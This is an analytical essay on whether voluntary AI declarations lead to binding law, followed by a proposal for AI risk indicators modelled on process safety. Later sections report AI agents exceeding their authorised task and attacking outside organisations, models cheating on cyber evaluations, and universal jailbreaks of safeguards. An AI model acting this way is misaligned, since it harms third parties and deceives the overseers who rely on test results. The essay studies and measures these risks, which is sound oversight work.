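Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often have good reasons to prefer soft law. It is easier to agree on, requires them to give up less sovereignty, and leaves room to change course when nobody knows which rules will work. Hard law, however, makes a promise more credible. In *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"*, Gruchalla-Wesierski made the bolder claim that the mere presence of soft law promotes a trend towards "hardening".

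Nonbinding declarations could lead to binding rules in at least four ways. A voluntary text can give negotiators a shared vocabulary, so that they argue about duties instead of definitions. A government that has publicly praised a voluntary rule will also find it awkward to oppose the same rule in a treaty. Officials and companies can try out a voluntary rule and fix its faults before anyone faces a penalty. Finally, the text can build support for binding rules among groups such as a secretariat, a campaign, or companies that already comply and want their rivals to bear the same costs.

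*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm (a standard of appropriate behaviour) spreads among states. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough have accepted the norm, others follow, partly to look respectable, and eventually people stop debating it. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach 20 countries, and then about 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years. Finnemore and Sikkink say that other states rarely start to follow in this way until a third of states have accepted a norm. Which states accept it also matters. France and Britain made land mines, so their decision in 1997 to support a ban probably counted for more than the support of countries that didn't make them.

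Many norms never reach the tipping point, and a voluntary rule can work without becoming binding. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give the example of SALT II, an arms treaty that the US observed for years without ratifying. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that binding and nonbinding law often work against each other. A government that dislikes a binding rule can promote a nonbinding text that undercuts it.

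### From voluntary consent to the Rotterdam Convention

Rules on the trade in hazardous chemicals began as voluntary and later became binding. By the 1970s, exporters were selling chemicals that their own governments had banned to countries with little capacity to check them. In 1985 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides. Hough traces the code to the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. UNEP, the UN's environment body, issued similar guidelines for industrial chemicals in 1987.

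UNEP and FAO both added a *prior informed consent* procedure in 1989. UNEP's *London Guidelines* (1989) define this as the principle that international shipments of banned or severely restricted chemicals should not go ahead without the importing country's agreement. According to FAO, a joint group of experts met eight times and put 27 products on the procedure's list, including 17 pesticides and five industrial chemicals.

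At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments called for a legally binding version of the voluntary procedure by 2000. Talks ran from March 1996 to March 1998, ending two years ahead of the deadline, according to the secretariat of the Rotterdam Convention. Governments adopted the treaty that September, and it entered into force on 24 February 2004, nearly 15 years after the voluntary procedure began.

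The evidence that the treaty descends from the voluntary procedure is very strong. The preamble to the *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* names the voluntary procedure. All 27 products went straight onto the treaty's list, and the same two UN bodies ran both schemes. The treaty also defines a "severely restricted" chemical in nearly the same words as UNEP's guidelines. Hough adds that the chemical industry moved from opposing a binding rule to supporting one in the early 1990s, after a campaign by the Pesticide Action Network.

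The treaty also changed the voluntary procedure, which governments rewrote in 1998 to match it and used until the treaty took effect in 2004. Krueger (2000), in *Information in International Environmental Governance*, found that the legally binding procedure had made information about the chemicals clearer and more transparent. But the treaty was not yet binding in 2000, so any improvement by then came from better rules that countries were still following voluntarily.

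Making the procedure binding did not ensure that countries followed it. *Continuing large-scale global trade and illegal trade of highly hazardous chemicals* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues, examined 66,156 trade records for 46 listed chemicals from 2004 to 2019. At least 25.7 million of the 64.5 million tonnes traded, or about 40%, went from one member to another that had refused consent.

The 40% figure is uncertain. Selin (2023), in *The effectiveness of global chemicals treaties*, points out that when importers' and exporters' figures differed, the researchers used the higher one. Records of countries' refusals are also unreliable. Smuggled and mislabelled shipments would push the true figure up. Trade fell for more than 70% of the chemicals, and the researchers count this in the treaty's favour. But Selin notes that other causes, such as private farming standards, may explain part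 of the fall. Unlike members of the ozone treaty, this treaty's members have never formally evaluated its effectiveness.

### Rules for multinational companies, which stalled

The UN has tried for about half a century to write binding rules for multinational companies. It began drafting a code of conduct in the 1970s and gave up in 1992. In 2011 its Human Rights Council endorsed the nonbinding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and in 2014 it set up a group to negotiate a treaty. That group had not agreed on a text by its session in late 2025. *Softness in International Instruments* (2024) describes soft law as filling the void that hard law has left.

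The chemicals treaty required much less of the countries that had to change than a treaty on multinationals would. Exporters have to respect a country's refusal to import a product, but they can sell to any country that accepts it. A treaty on multinationals could expose companies to lawsuits in their home countries over harm done abroad, and many of those countries have resisted it. The chemicals negotiators could also start from a working procedure with a list of products, while the Guiding Principles left companies to decide most of the details.

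The Guiding Principles influenced law by another route. They popularised "human rights due diligence", meaning that a company should look for abuses in its business and deal with them. France passed a law in 2017 requiring large companies to do something similar, and the EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024, which it has since narrowed. A declaration can therefore lead to national or regional law even if states never adopt a treaty.

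These cases can't show how often declarations lead to binding rules, because people mostly write histories of the successes. Suppose governments issue 200 declarations, 10 of which lead to treaties, and two other treaties begin without a declaration. Then 10 of the 12 treaties (83%) followed a declaration, but 5% of the declarations led to a treaty. Only the second figure is useful for judging a new declaration, and nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of it.

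### The AI declarations, text by text

The first widely shared text on AI came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The table tracks that text and the main summit texts.

| Text | Backers | Notable absences | What it added | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | 42 countries | China, which backed the G20's version a month later | Shared values for AI policy | |
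| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | The risk of catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Most detail on everyday uses |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | A plan to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk | Little |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | US and UK | Energy use, jobs and wider access to AI | The work on thresholds |
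| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | None of the leading AI powers | Poorer countries' access to computing power and skills | Little, as Paris had already dropped the thresholds |

The number of signatories grew strongly after Seoul, but commitments about the most dangerous models peaked there and then declined. The ministers at Seoul hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for the French summit, but the Paris statement contained none.

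Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons, which a tally of refusals would not show. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation.

Companies' promises at the summits changed in a similar way. At Seoul, they included holding back models that were too dangerous. At New Delhi, several leading developers promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both are useful, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

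By Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb, a norm tips when about a third of states have adopted it, which would be 64 of the UN's 193 members. About 15% of members signed at Bletchley, about 31% at Paris and more than 40% at New Delhi. The share passed a third in 2026, but the growth is hard to interpret because the texts gained signatories as they became broader and committed them to less on frontier models. If more than 80 countries share a norm, it is roughly that AI should be trustworthy and its benefits widespread. There is no sign that a third of the world's governments have accepted a limit on dangerous models.

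Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that a norm usually needs specific rules before it spreads widely, so that everyone knows what counts as breaking it. The land mine ban made this very clear, but it is hard to say what a government would have to do to break the Bletchley Declaration.

Some of what the summits set up has lasted longer than the commitments. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, now in its second edition, and the network of safety institutes grew out of the Seoul summit. These bodies could provide support for a later agreement, much as the FAO and UNEP experts did for chemicals.

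The UN has a separate process, but neither of the two bodies it created has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanford HAI records that in August 2025 the General Assembly approved an international scientific panel on AI, which summarises evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a forum for discussion. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. Meetings of the dialogue are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

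Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 also includes China's 13-point plan for global AI governance and the US-led Pax Silica Declaration, which concerns supply chains for semiconductors and other AI hardware, not safety.

### What reached AI law, and where it came from

Several binding AI rules resemble earlier voluntary texts. Judging from the chemicals treaty, evidence that a rule descends from an earlier text could include a mention of that text, shared wording, or the same people working on both. Dates can rule out a connection.

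| Voluntary text | Later rule | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI system | Definition in the EU's AI Act | Nearly 30 consecutive words are the same | Descent |
| EU expert group's ethics guidelines, 2019 | General principles in the AI Act | The act's preamble mentions them | Descent |
| Companies' frontier safety frameworks | California's SB 53 | The law's findings mention the frameworks | Descent |
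| Seoul company promises | Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | Similar content and some of the same people | Probable descent |
| Bletchley Declaration | AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Similar list of dangers, but tight timing | Slight influence at most |
| Seoul company promises | SB 53 | Similar content, but an earlier bill already had it | Mostly resemblance |

The OECD definition of AI is the clearest case of shared vocabulary. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI partly through a list of techniques. Lawmakers replaced that definition with wording close to the OECD's, explaining in the preamble that they wanted to align with the work of international organisations. But a definition only settles what a law covers, so lawmakers could have adopted it without following the OECD's principles that AI should be robust and accountable.

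Bletchley probably had little influence on the AI Act. EU negotiators reached their deal on the act in December 2023, about five weeks after the summit, and had been arguing over general-purpose models for months. The act's preamble says that "international approaches" had identified risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which seems to refer to Bletchley and a parallel G7 process. That is reasonable evidence that the summit affected the list of risks, but not that it led to the act's duties.

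The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, the day EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, so it came too late to influence the act itself. The promises companies made there could still shape the code of practice, whose drafters spent the following year working out how developers should carry out the act's duties. The act required the EU's AI Office to take international approaches into account in that work. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report commissioned at Bletchley, also chaired the code's working group on technical safeguards.

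The code's content is also close to what companies promised at Seoul. Signatories must write a framework with tiers of risk and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The overlap could partly reflect standard risk management practice, which both sets of drafters knew, rather than Seoul's influence.

California's SB 53 can be traced more to the companies' voluntary practices than to the Seoul summit. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that some large developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers were reporting enough and concluded that reporting should be mandatory. Anthropic had published its framework eight months before the summit. The stronger California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, which required a written safety protocol, was introduced three months before the summit.

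The Seoul summit may still have helped. Its deadline led more companies to have frameworks by 2025, so a law requiring them would have seemed less of a burden. Stanford HAI's timeline includes another step, a June 2025 report commissioned by Newsom that recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. He signed SB 53 that September. New York and Illinois could then borrow from California's law, and that kind of influence doesn't require a declaration.

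The voluntary texts seem to have affected what the laws require more than whether the laws passed. This doesn't show that the laws depended on those texts, since legislators could have borrowed the requirements for safety plans and incident reports from aviation or nuclear power.

Lawmakers also took up some promises more readily than others. California made the promise to publish a framework law, but the promise to stop if a model is too dangerous binds a developer there only if its own framework includes it. In the EU, the promise to stop is in the code, which companies can decline to sign. If this is typical, the parts of a voluntary text that companies already find easy become binding first.

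### When a voluntary scheme takes the place of a law

The opposing view is that companies regulate themselves to avoid being regulated. The Bhopal disaster, which prompted the FAO's code, also led the chemical industry to set up its Responsible Care programme. From 1989, the main US trade association required its members to follow principles and practices on safety and pollution. For the first decade or so, no outside auditor checked whether they complied, and breaking the rules had almost no consequences.

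Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in 2000, using emissions data from about 3,600 US plants between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's toxic emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry. Companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers, and members improved more slowly than non-members. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a longer period and tried to correct for the kind of company that joined. They estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

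These studies show that self-regulation without penalties can fail, but they don't show that Responsible Care delayed any law. Congress passed much stricter rules on toxic air pollution in 1990, a year after the programme began. The main US law on industrial chemicals went without major reform from 1976 to 2016, but the programme didn't exist for the first 13 of those years, and the lack of reform after that has many possible causes. The studies also depended on emissions data that plants had to report under a 1986 law.

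Whether nonbinding declarations lead to binding rules depends partly on whether voluntary programmes reduce the demand for laws. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in experiments published in 2019. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about possible regulations, and told some of them that companies had adopted a modest voluntary programme. In all three groups, people who were told this were less keen on stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

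Even a small effect could matter. If 55 of 100 legislators support a law and a voluntary scheme persuades one in ten of them to wait, support falls to about 49 or 50, and the law may fail.

But the experiments measured people's reactions to short descriptions, and real campaigns go on for years. A scandal can undo the effect, and it can do more damage to a company that has just promised to behave. Companies may also come to support a law after paying to comply with a voluntary scheme, as the chemical exporters did with prior informed consent.

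Who ran the two chemical schemes may explain much of why their outcomes differed. UN bodies ran the consent procedure, and importing countries that wanted it could press for a treaty. Chemical companies ran Responsible Care themselves, and no outside group had a formal role in tightening it. The White House accord of 2026 looks more like Responsible Care, since participating companies choose their own auditors. The EU code looks more like the consent procedure, because a public body oversees it and can act on what it learns.

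### What each view predicts

Both views predict more voluntary texts, so the number of texts can't decide between them. They differ on what should happen next.

| By the end of 2028 | If voluntary texts lead to law | If voluntary texts replace law |
|---|---|---|
| The White House accord | Congress makes outside audits compulsory and borrows the accord's terms | Opponents of a federal law cite the accord as a reason to wait |
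| US state laws on frontier models | Congress overrides them only in return for federal duties | Congress overrides them and relies on company promises |
| The EU code | The Commission makes its contents binding on companies that didn't sign | Signatories use it to resist stricter rules |
| The next AI summit, due in Geneva in 2027 | Governments agree on a threshold or on what counts as a breach | More governments sign a vaguer text |
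| The UN process | The General Assembly sets a mandate and a date for a treaty | More panels and dialogues |

The row on the EU code is the easiest to check. Under the AI Act, the Commission can approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU, so the Commission could give the code more legal force without a new law. A federal audit requirement would be stronger evidence, because it would bind several companies that signed the accord.

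Both views may be right in different places. In the EU and California, legislators already wanted to act, and voluntary texts gave them something to copy. In Washington, the president prefers a voluntary accord and his administration is trying to block state laws, so the accord is more likely to be a substitute for binding rules. The Democrats who won Congress in November may want binding rules, but they would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

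The chemicals treaty took nearly 15 years to go from voluntary consent to binding law. At that pace, a treaty based on the Bletchley Declaration would take effect in 2038. California had a signed law two years after the first company framework. If voluntary commitments become binding in time to affect the next few generations of models, they will therefore probably do so through national or EU law, where companies can also lobby against them most effectively.

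The best early sign of a treaty would be an instruction to negotiate one by a set date. Governments gave chemicals negotiators such an instruction in 1992, three years after voluntary consent began. The third anniversary of the Bletchley Declaration passed in November 2026, and no one appears to have set such a date for AI.

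## Indicators closer to risk than policy counts

The members of the chemicals treaty have never formally evaluated whether it works. Chemical and oil companies measure danger in their own plants much more carefully, partly because of a March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had for years taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. But managers can cut injuries from slips and falls without making an explosion any less likely.

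Counts of AI policies have a similar problem, and the refiners' response is a useful guide to fixing it. In 2007 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the steelworkers' union write a standard for indicators of *process safety*, the prevention of major fires, explosions and toxic releases. The Board asked for both leading and lagging indicators, as quoted in Keim (2012), *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*. A *lagging indicator* records harm that has already happened. A *leading indicator* measures something that tends to change before the harm does, such as how many safety valves are overdue for inspection.

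### Four tiers, from explosions to routines

API's *Recommended Practice 754* (third edition, 2021) sorts indicators into four tiers. The process safety examples in the table come from a matching guide, *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. The AI equivalents are rough.

| Tier | Process safety | Rough AI equivalent |
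|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release or fire that kills someone, forces an evacuation or costs at least $100,000 | An AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems |
| 2 | A smaller release, a less serious injury, or a fire that costs $2,500 to $100,000 | An agent goes beyond its task and affects outsiders slightly |
| 3 | A near miss, or a challenge to a safety system | A safeguard fails under test, or a person stops an unauthorised action in time |
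| 4 | Audits, management reviews and observations of daily work | Whether the developer ran its tests, fixed the faults and protected its model weights |

Tier 1 is the most lagging indicator and Tier 4 the most leading, but an indicator can be both lagging and leading. A Tier 2 event is a harm in itself and also a warning that the barriers against a Tier 1 event are weak.

Policy counts fall below Tier 4. A count of laws shows only that some rule requires safety tests, while a Tier 4 indicator might be the share of planned tests that a developer finished on time.

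Lower tiers provide evidence sooner. Suppose a plant has one major release and 100 near misses a year, and a new manager halves the rate of both. After one year, near misses would have fallen from 100 to about 50, far more than luck could explain. After ten years, the plant would have had about five major releases instead of ten, a difference that could still be luck. But near misses are a good guide only if they have the same causes as major releases. BP mistakenly relied on injury rates, which did not meet that condition. An AI agent's small violations in a test plausibly have the same causes as a catastrophic loss of control, but nobody has established this.

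Companies also turn their counts into rates. CCPS divides the number of events by hours worked and multiplies by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with two Tier 1 events in a million hours has a rate of 0.4. A larger one with five events in ten million hours has a rate of 0.1, so the site with more events has the better record. CCPS also scores each Tier 1 event for severity, with 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in categories such as injuries and effects on the community.

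These indicators can still mislead. In 2021 API and CCPS moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting spills of moderate ones. CCPS warned that the number of reported events might fall without any drop in actual spills. The industry also had a large influence on the standard, and three unions withdrew from the drafting group in August 2009, according to Keim.

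API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside each facility. That division would work badly for AI, because major AI disasters are so rare that most of the evidence is in Tiers 3 and 4. Companies have a reason to keep near misses private, since staff may report fewer of them if each one makes headlines. Publishing rates without details would avoid some of this underreporting.

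### Five tests for an AI indicator

CCPS wants indicators that trained people would measure in the same way, that auditors can check, and that are unaffected by pressure for a particular result. Five tests seem most important for AI.

An indicator should be tied to a stated harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, so that people can debate whether a change in the number affects the chance of that harm. It should cover the riskiest developer, and any average should at least give more weight to the developers that matter most. Someone other than the developer should measure it, because companies that choose what to measure will tend to choose what makes them look good. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that nearly all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but that their reporting on safety and other responsible-AI benchmarks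 is patchy.

An indicator should also have a denominator, as the refiners' rates do, and it should be able to get worse. A running total of laws cannot get worse, and neither can the result of a capability test that every new model passes. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building. The first time AISI used the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in just over five hours. A test this easy for the newest models can no longer show that the danger is growing.

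A yearly count of state AI laws passes two of the five tests, because outsiders compile it and it can go down. Most of the indicators below pass three or four, and none passes all five.

### Outside testing before release

One indicator closer to risk is the share of released frontier models that outsiders tested before release. Nobody appears to publish it. The US center's 40 evaluations can't be converted to a share without the total number of models released. AISI published cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, but a list of tested models doesn't show how many went untested.

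The share of frontier models that get outside testing could look good while the riskiest models went untested. If the five developers with US testing agreements released 15 frontier models in a year, all tested, and other capable developers released ten without any outside test, the share would be 60%, but the untested 40% would all come from the companies outsiders know least about. If one of those companies published a model's weights without giving testers early access, they could start only on release day, when anyone could download the model.

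The main flaw is that release may be the wrong time to check. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing. In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI paused the internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. An indicator based on release would miss any risk that work had already created. A better denominator would include every model that a company lets its own staff or agents use, though only the company would know the number.

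Test results are also getting harder to interpret. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that passes an outside test may therefore have cheated.

### Expert time needed to defeat safeguards

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it should refuse. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts took ten minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness, and over seven hours to jailbreak the second, which required a new attack.

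The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison covers only two systems and one kind of request, help with biological weapons, which is among the most heavily defended. Getting answers to other kinds of harmful request was often much easier. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and it has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested.

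Because an attacker can choose which model to use, the shortest time among capable models matters more than the longest. More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting attacks. In a public competition that AISI helped to run, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

The main flaw in measuring the expert time needed to jailbreak a system is that it depends on the attacker as well as the safeguards. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Tools like this can cut the expert time needed even if the safeguards stay the same. Unless testers repeat old attacks alongside new ones, nobody can tell whether a drop in that time comes from weaker safeguards or better attackers.

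OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose and ran the tests. If attempts were independent, five tries would get at least one answer 36% of the time from Astra and 93% from Sol. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real attackers succeed, because attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences, such as separate classifiers and account monitoring.

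Some jailbreaks also matter much more than others. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a jailbreak severity scale. According to SecurityBrief UK, it runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains. If testers adopted a common scale, AISI could report the hours needed for a serious jailbreak separately from those for a trivial one.

Good safeguards on the leading models mostly gain time, so it is useful to measure how much. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This indicator does well on the five tests because AISI measures it independently, it covers the developers that are hardest to regulate, and it can get worse, as it did when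 the gap narrowed.

### Unauthorised actions per thousand agent runs

An unauthorised action is one that goes beyond what the operator allowed the agent to do. The best public data on such actions come from an accident described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute ran seven models 122 times in a cyber exercise, and some of the agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

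| Model | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised action | Rate per 1,000 runs | Total actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 209 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 29 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 82 | 19 |

If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large between Sol and Mythos 5, in Sol's favour, less than 2% of the time. But they weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files left by earlier ones. The zeros for the five other models also don't rule out a substantial violation rate. With a true rate of about 66 per thousand, 44 runs would show no violations 5% of the time.

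These rates don't apply to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't finish the task without going beyond it. AISI also can't say when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to finish it properly.

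The most recent figures come from a simulation that could not harm anyone outside it. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI had switched off its cyber safeguards for these tests too.

OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol. That claim and AISI's result could both be true, since a model can behave better in many situations and worse in one. Someone who cares mainly about loss of control should probably give more weight to AISI's result, because an outsider produced it and it concerns a specific harm. But that result covers only one scenario, and OpenAI's tests may resemble normal use more closely.

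The main flaw is that the rate depends heavily on the test. Sol's rate was 29 per thousand in AISI's July exercise and 63 in the simulation, so comparisons make sense only within the same test. A thousand runs are also too few to reliably find rare failures. If an agent breaks its limits once in 100,000 runs, a thousand runs have a 1% chance of catching it, but a company that runs the agent a million times a day would have about ten violations. Estimating such rates requires monitoring real use, and the developers hold that data.

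### Share of reported faults fixed

One indicator is the share of reported faults that a developer fixed and a tester confirmed as fixed. No developer or institute appears to publish it. Some of the data exist, because OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds.

The nearest public example concerns AISI's own faults. After its July incident, the institute promised to tighten internet access, monitor evaluations as they run and rethink how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. That is a completion rate of 100% in about two months, but AISI both wrote the list and judged whether it had made the changes.

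The main flaw is that minor faults can dominate the share. Suppose testers report 40 faults and the developer fixes 37, which is 93%. Process safety's severity points change the picture:

| Severity points per fault | Faults reported | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 27 | 1 | 0 |

The faults are worth 102 points in total and the fixed ones are worth 57, so the weighted share is 56%. The developer could also raise the unweighted share by encouraging testers to report more trivial faults. Counting only severe faults would prevent this, provided someone other than the developer decides which faults are severe.

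For an open-weight model, the share of faults fixed stays at zero in every copy that people have already downloaded.

### Security level of model weights

This indicator rates how well a developer protects its model weights from theft. A thief could run Mythos 5 without its safeguards, and Anthropic thinks that in this form it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. The usual security scale comes from RAND, the US research organisation, and has five levels, from stopping amateurs at level 1 to stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states at level 5.

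No outside body appears to publish a security rating for any developer. In August 2026 OpenAI listed stronger weight protection and encryption among its new controls for more capable models, but the list doesn't show what level of security those controls achieve. Anthropic designed the safeguards it activated in May 2025 to stop criminal groups, not the most capable states.

The indicator's main flaw is that a security level describes what the defences should be able to stop. A successful thief may leave no trace, so a developer could report level 3 for years after losing its weights. An outside team could try to steal a decoy file that the developer protects the same way as its weights, and auditors could publish the highest level of attack that failed. Few companies would volunteer for this test if their rivals didn't have to take it.

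Averages of security levels are especially misleading because the worst-protected copy of a model determines the risk. If a developer keeps its weights at level 4 but gives a copy to a cloud company that protects it at level 2, the model is at level 2.

### Time from incident to detection and disclosure

A slow response gives an agent more time to do damage and leaves victims unable to protect themselves. The delay has two parts:

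time to detection = date the operator noticed − date the incident began

time to disclosure = date the affected people learned − date the operator noticed

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Nobody told the government until 10 September, 84 days later. That delay includes the time taken to notice the access and the time taken to report it. If noticing took longer, the remedy is better monitoring, and if reporting took longer, it is a stronger duty to report.

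| Incident in 2026 | Began | Disclosure | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent reached Medicare files | 18 June | To the US government, 10 September | 84 |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | By Hugging Face to the public, 16 July | 5 |
| Agents in AISI's tests acted against outsiders | 25 July | To the public, by 5 August | At most 11 |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | April for the earliest tests | To the public, 30 July | About 90 or more |

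The Hugging Face figure is short mainly because the victim disclosed the breach itself. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents had probably carried it out. Measured from that date, its time to disclosure was minus four days, because the public already knew about the breach. Full reports from OpenAI and outside investigators followed on 26 August, day 46. A table could accurately list the incident as 5, 9 or 46 days, depending on which event it counts.

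The two OpenAI cases suggest that discovery depended partly on whether someone at the target noticed. Hugging Face detected an attack that involved about 700 agents, by METR's count. A single agent that opens some files is much easier to miss. A regulator that looked only at the Hugging Face case could conclude that serious incidents come to light within a week.

AISI took three days to notice its own incident, then contained it within about an hour. The institute had no system for watching that evaluation as it ran, so it relied on its general security monitoring to detect the incident. AISI disclosed the incident at most eight days after detecting it, since Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was discussing the disclosure on 5 August.

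New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn of it. The Medicare delay was 28 times as long, but the act doesn't take effect until January 2027. A developer that never looks for incidents would never trigger the deadline, so a legal deadline can shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it.

This indicator's main flaw is that it leaves out undetected incidents, which have the longest delays. It can also penalise careful checking. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and if it found one case that had gone unnoticed for 200 days, its average time to detection would rise from three days to about 100. Reporting cases from such audits separately from those found by routine monitoring would solve most of this.

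### Why raw incident counts mislead

The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database's count between 2024 and 2025 has at least three possible sources:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that people record

If AI use doubled over the year and people recorded the same share of harms, harm per use fell by 22%. If use grew by only 20%, harm per use rose by 29%. If use doubled but the share of harms recorded fell by a third because journalists had grown used to such stories, harm per use rose by 17%. The 55% rise in recorded harms is therefore consistent with AI becoming safer or more dangerous to use, although total harm went up in all three cases.

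Use is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, but the number of users is a poor denominator for accidents involving agents, because one person can start hundreds of them. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach involved about 1,200 agents. Hours of unsupervised work by agents would be closer to the refiners' measure of hours worked, and developers could calculate them from their logs.

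There is also no agreed unit for counting AI incidents. AISI's July episode could count as one security incident, ten runs or 19 actions. A database with one entry each for AISI and Hugging Face would treat a set of mostly failed attempts as equal to a successful attack on a major company. Refiners avoid some of this problem by setting thresholds for the quantity released within an hour, but AI has no equivalent.

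Reporting rules will also change the number of known incidents. When New York's duty to report takes effect in 2027, the count may jump simply because developers have to disclose more. A country with strict reporting could then look more dangerous than one where companies keep quiet. For the next year or two, a rising count may even be good news, if the new reports are mostly of minor events that companies would previously have kept to themselves.

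### Policy counts beside the indicators in 2026

The table compares the latest 2026 figure for each measure with the one before it, and the last column gives the conclusion someone would draw from the numbers alone. Policy counts and risk indicators conflict most on loss of control. The number of states with rules on frontier developers doubled, while the rate of unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulation was more than four times as high for OpenAI's newer model as for its older one. The risk indicators also conflict with one another, because Astra refuses more harmful requests than Sol but goes beyond its task more often. A company can make a model harder to misuse without making it easier to control. Four of the measures closest to the risk have no pair of comparable figures.

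| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure in 2026 | Reading from the numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy counts** | | | |
| State AI laws passed by 1 July (NYU) | 121 in 2025 | 109 | Slightly worse |
| States with rules on frontier developers | 2 at the end of 2025 | 4 | Better |
| AI safety institutes, including India's and China's | About 12 | About 12 | No change |
| Countries backing the latest summit text | About 60 | More than 80 | Better |
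| Companies signing the White House accord | None | 6 | Better |
| **Indicators closer to risk** | | | |
| Share of frontier models that outsiders tested before release | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Expert time to defeat the better-defended system (AISI) | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours six months later | No newer figure | Better in 2025, unknown since |
| Cyber jailbreak requests refused (OpenAI's own tests) | 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5%, GPT-6 Astra | Better |
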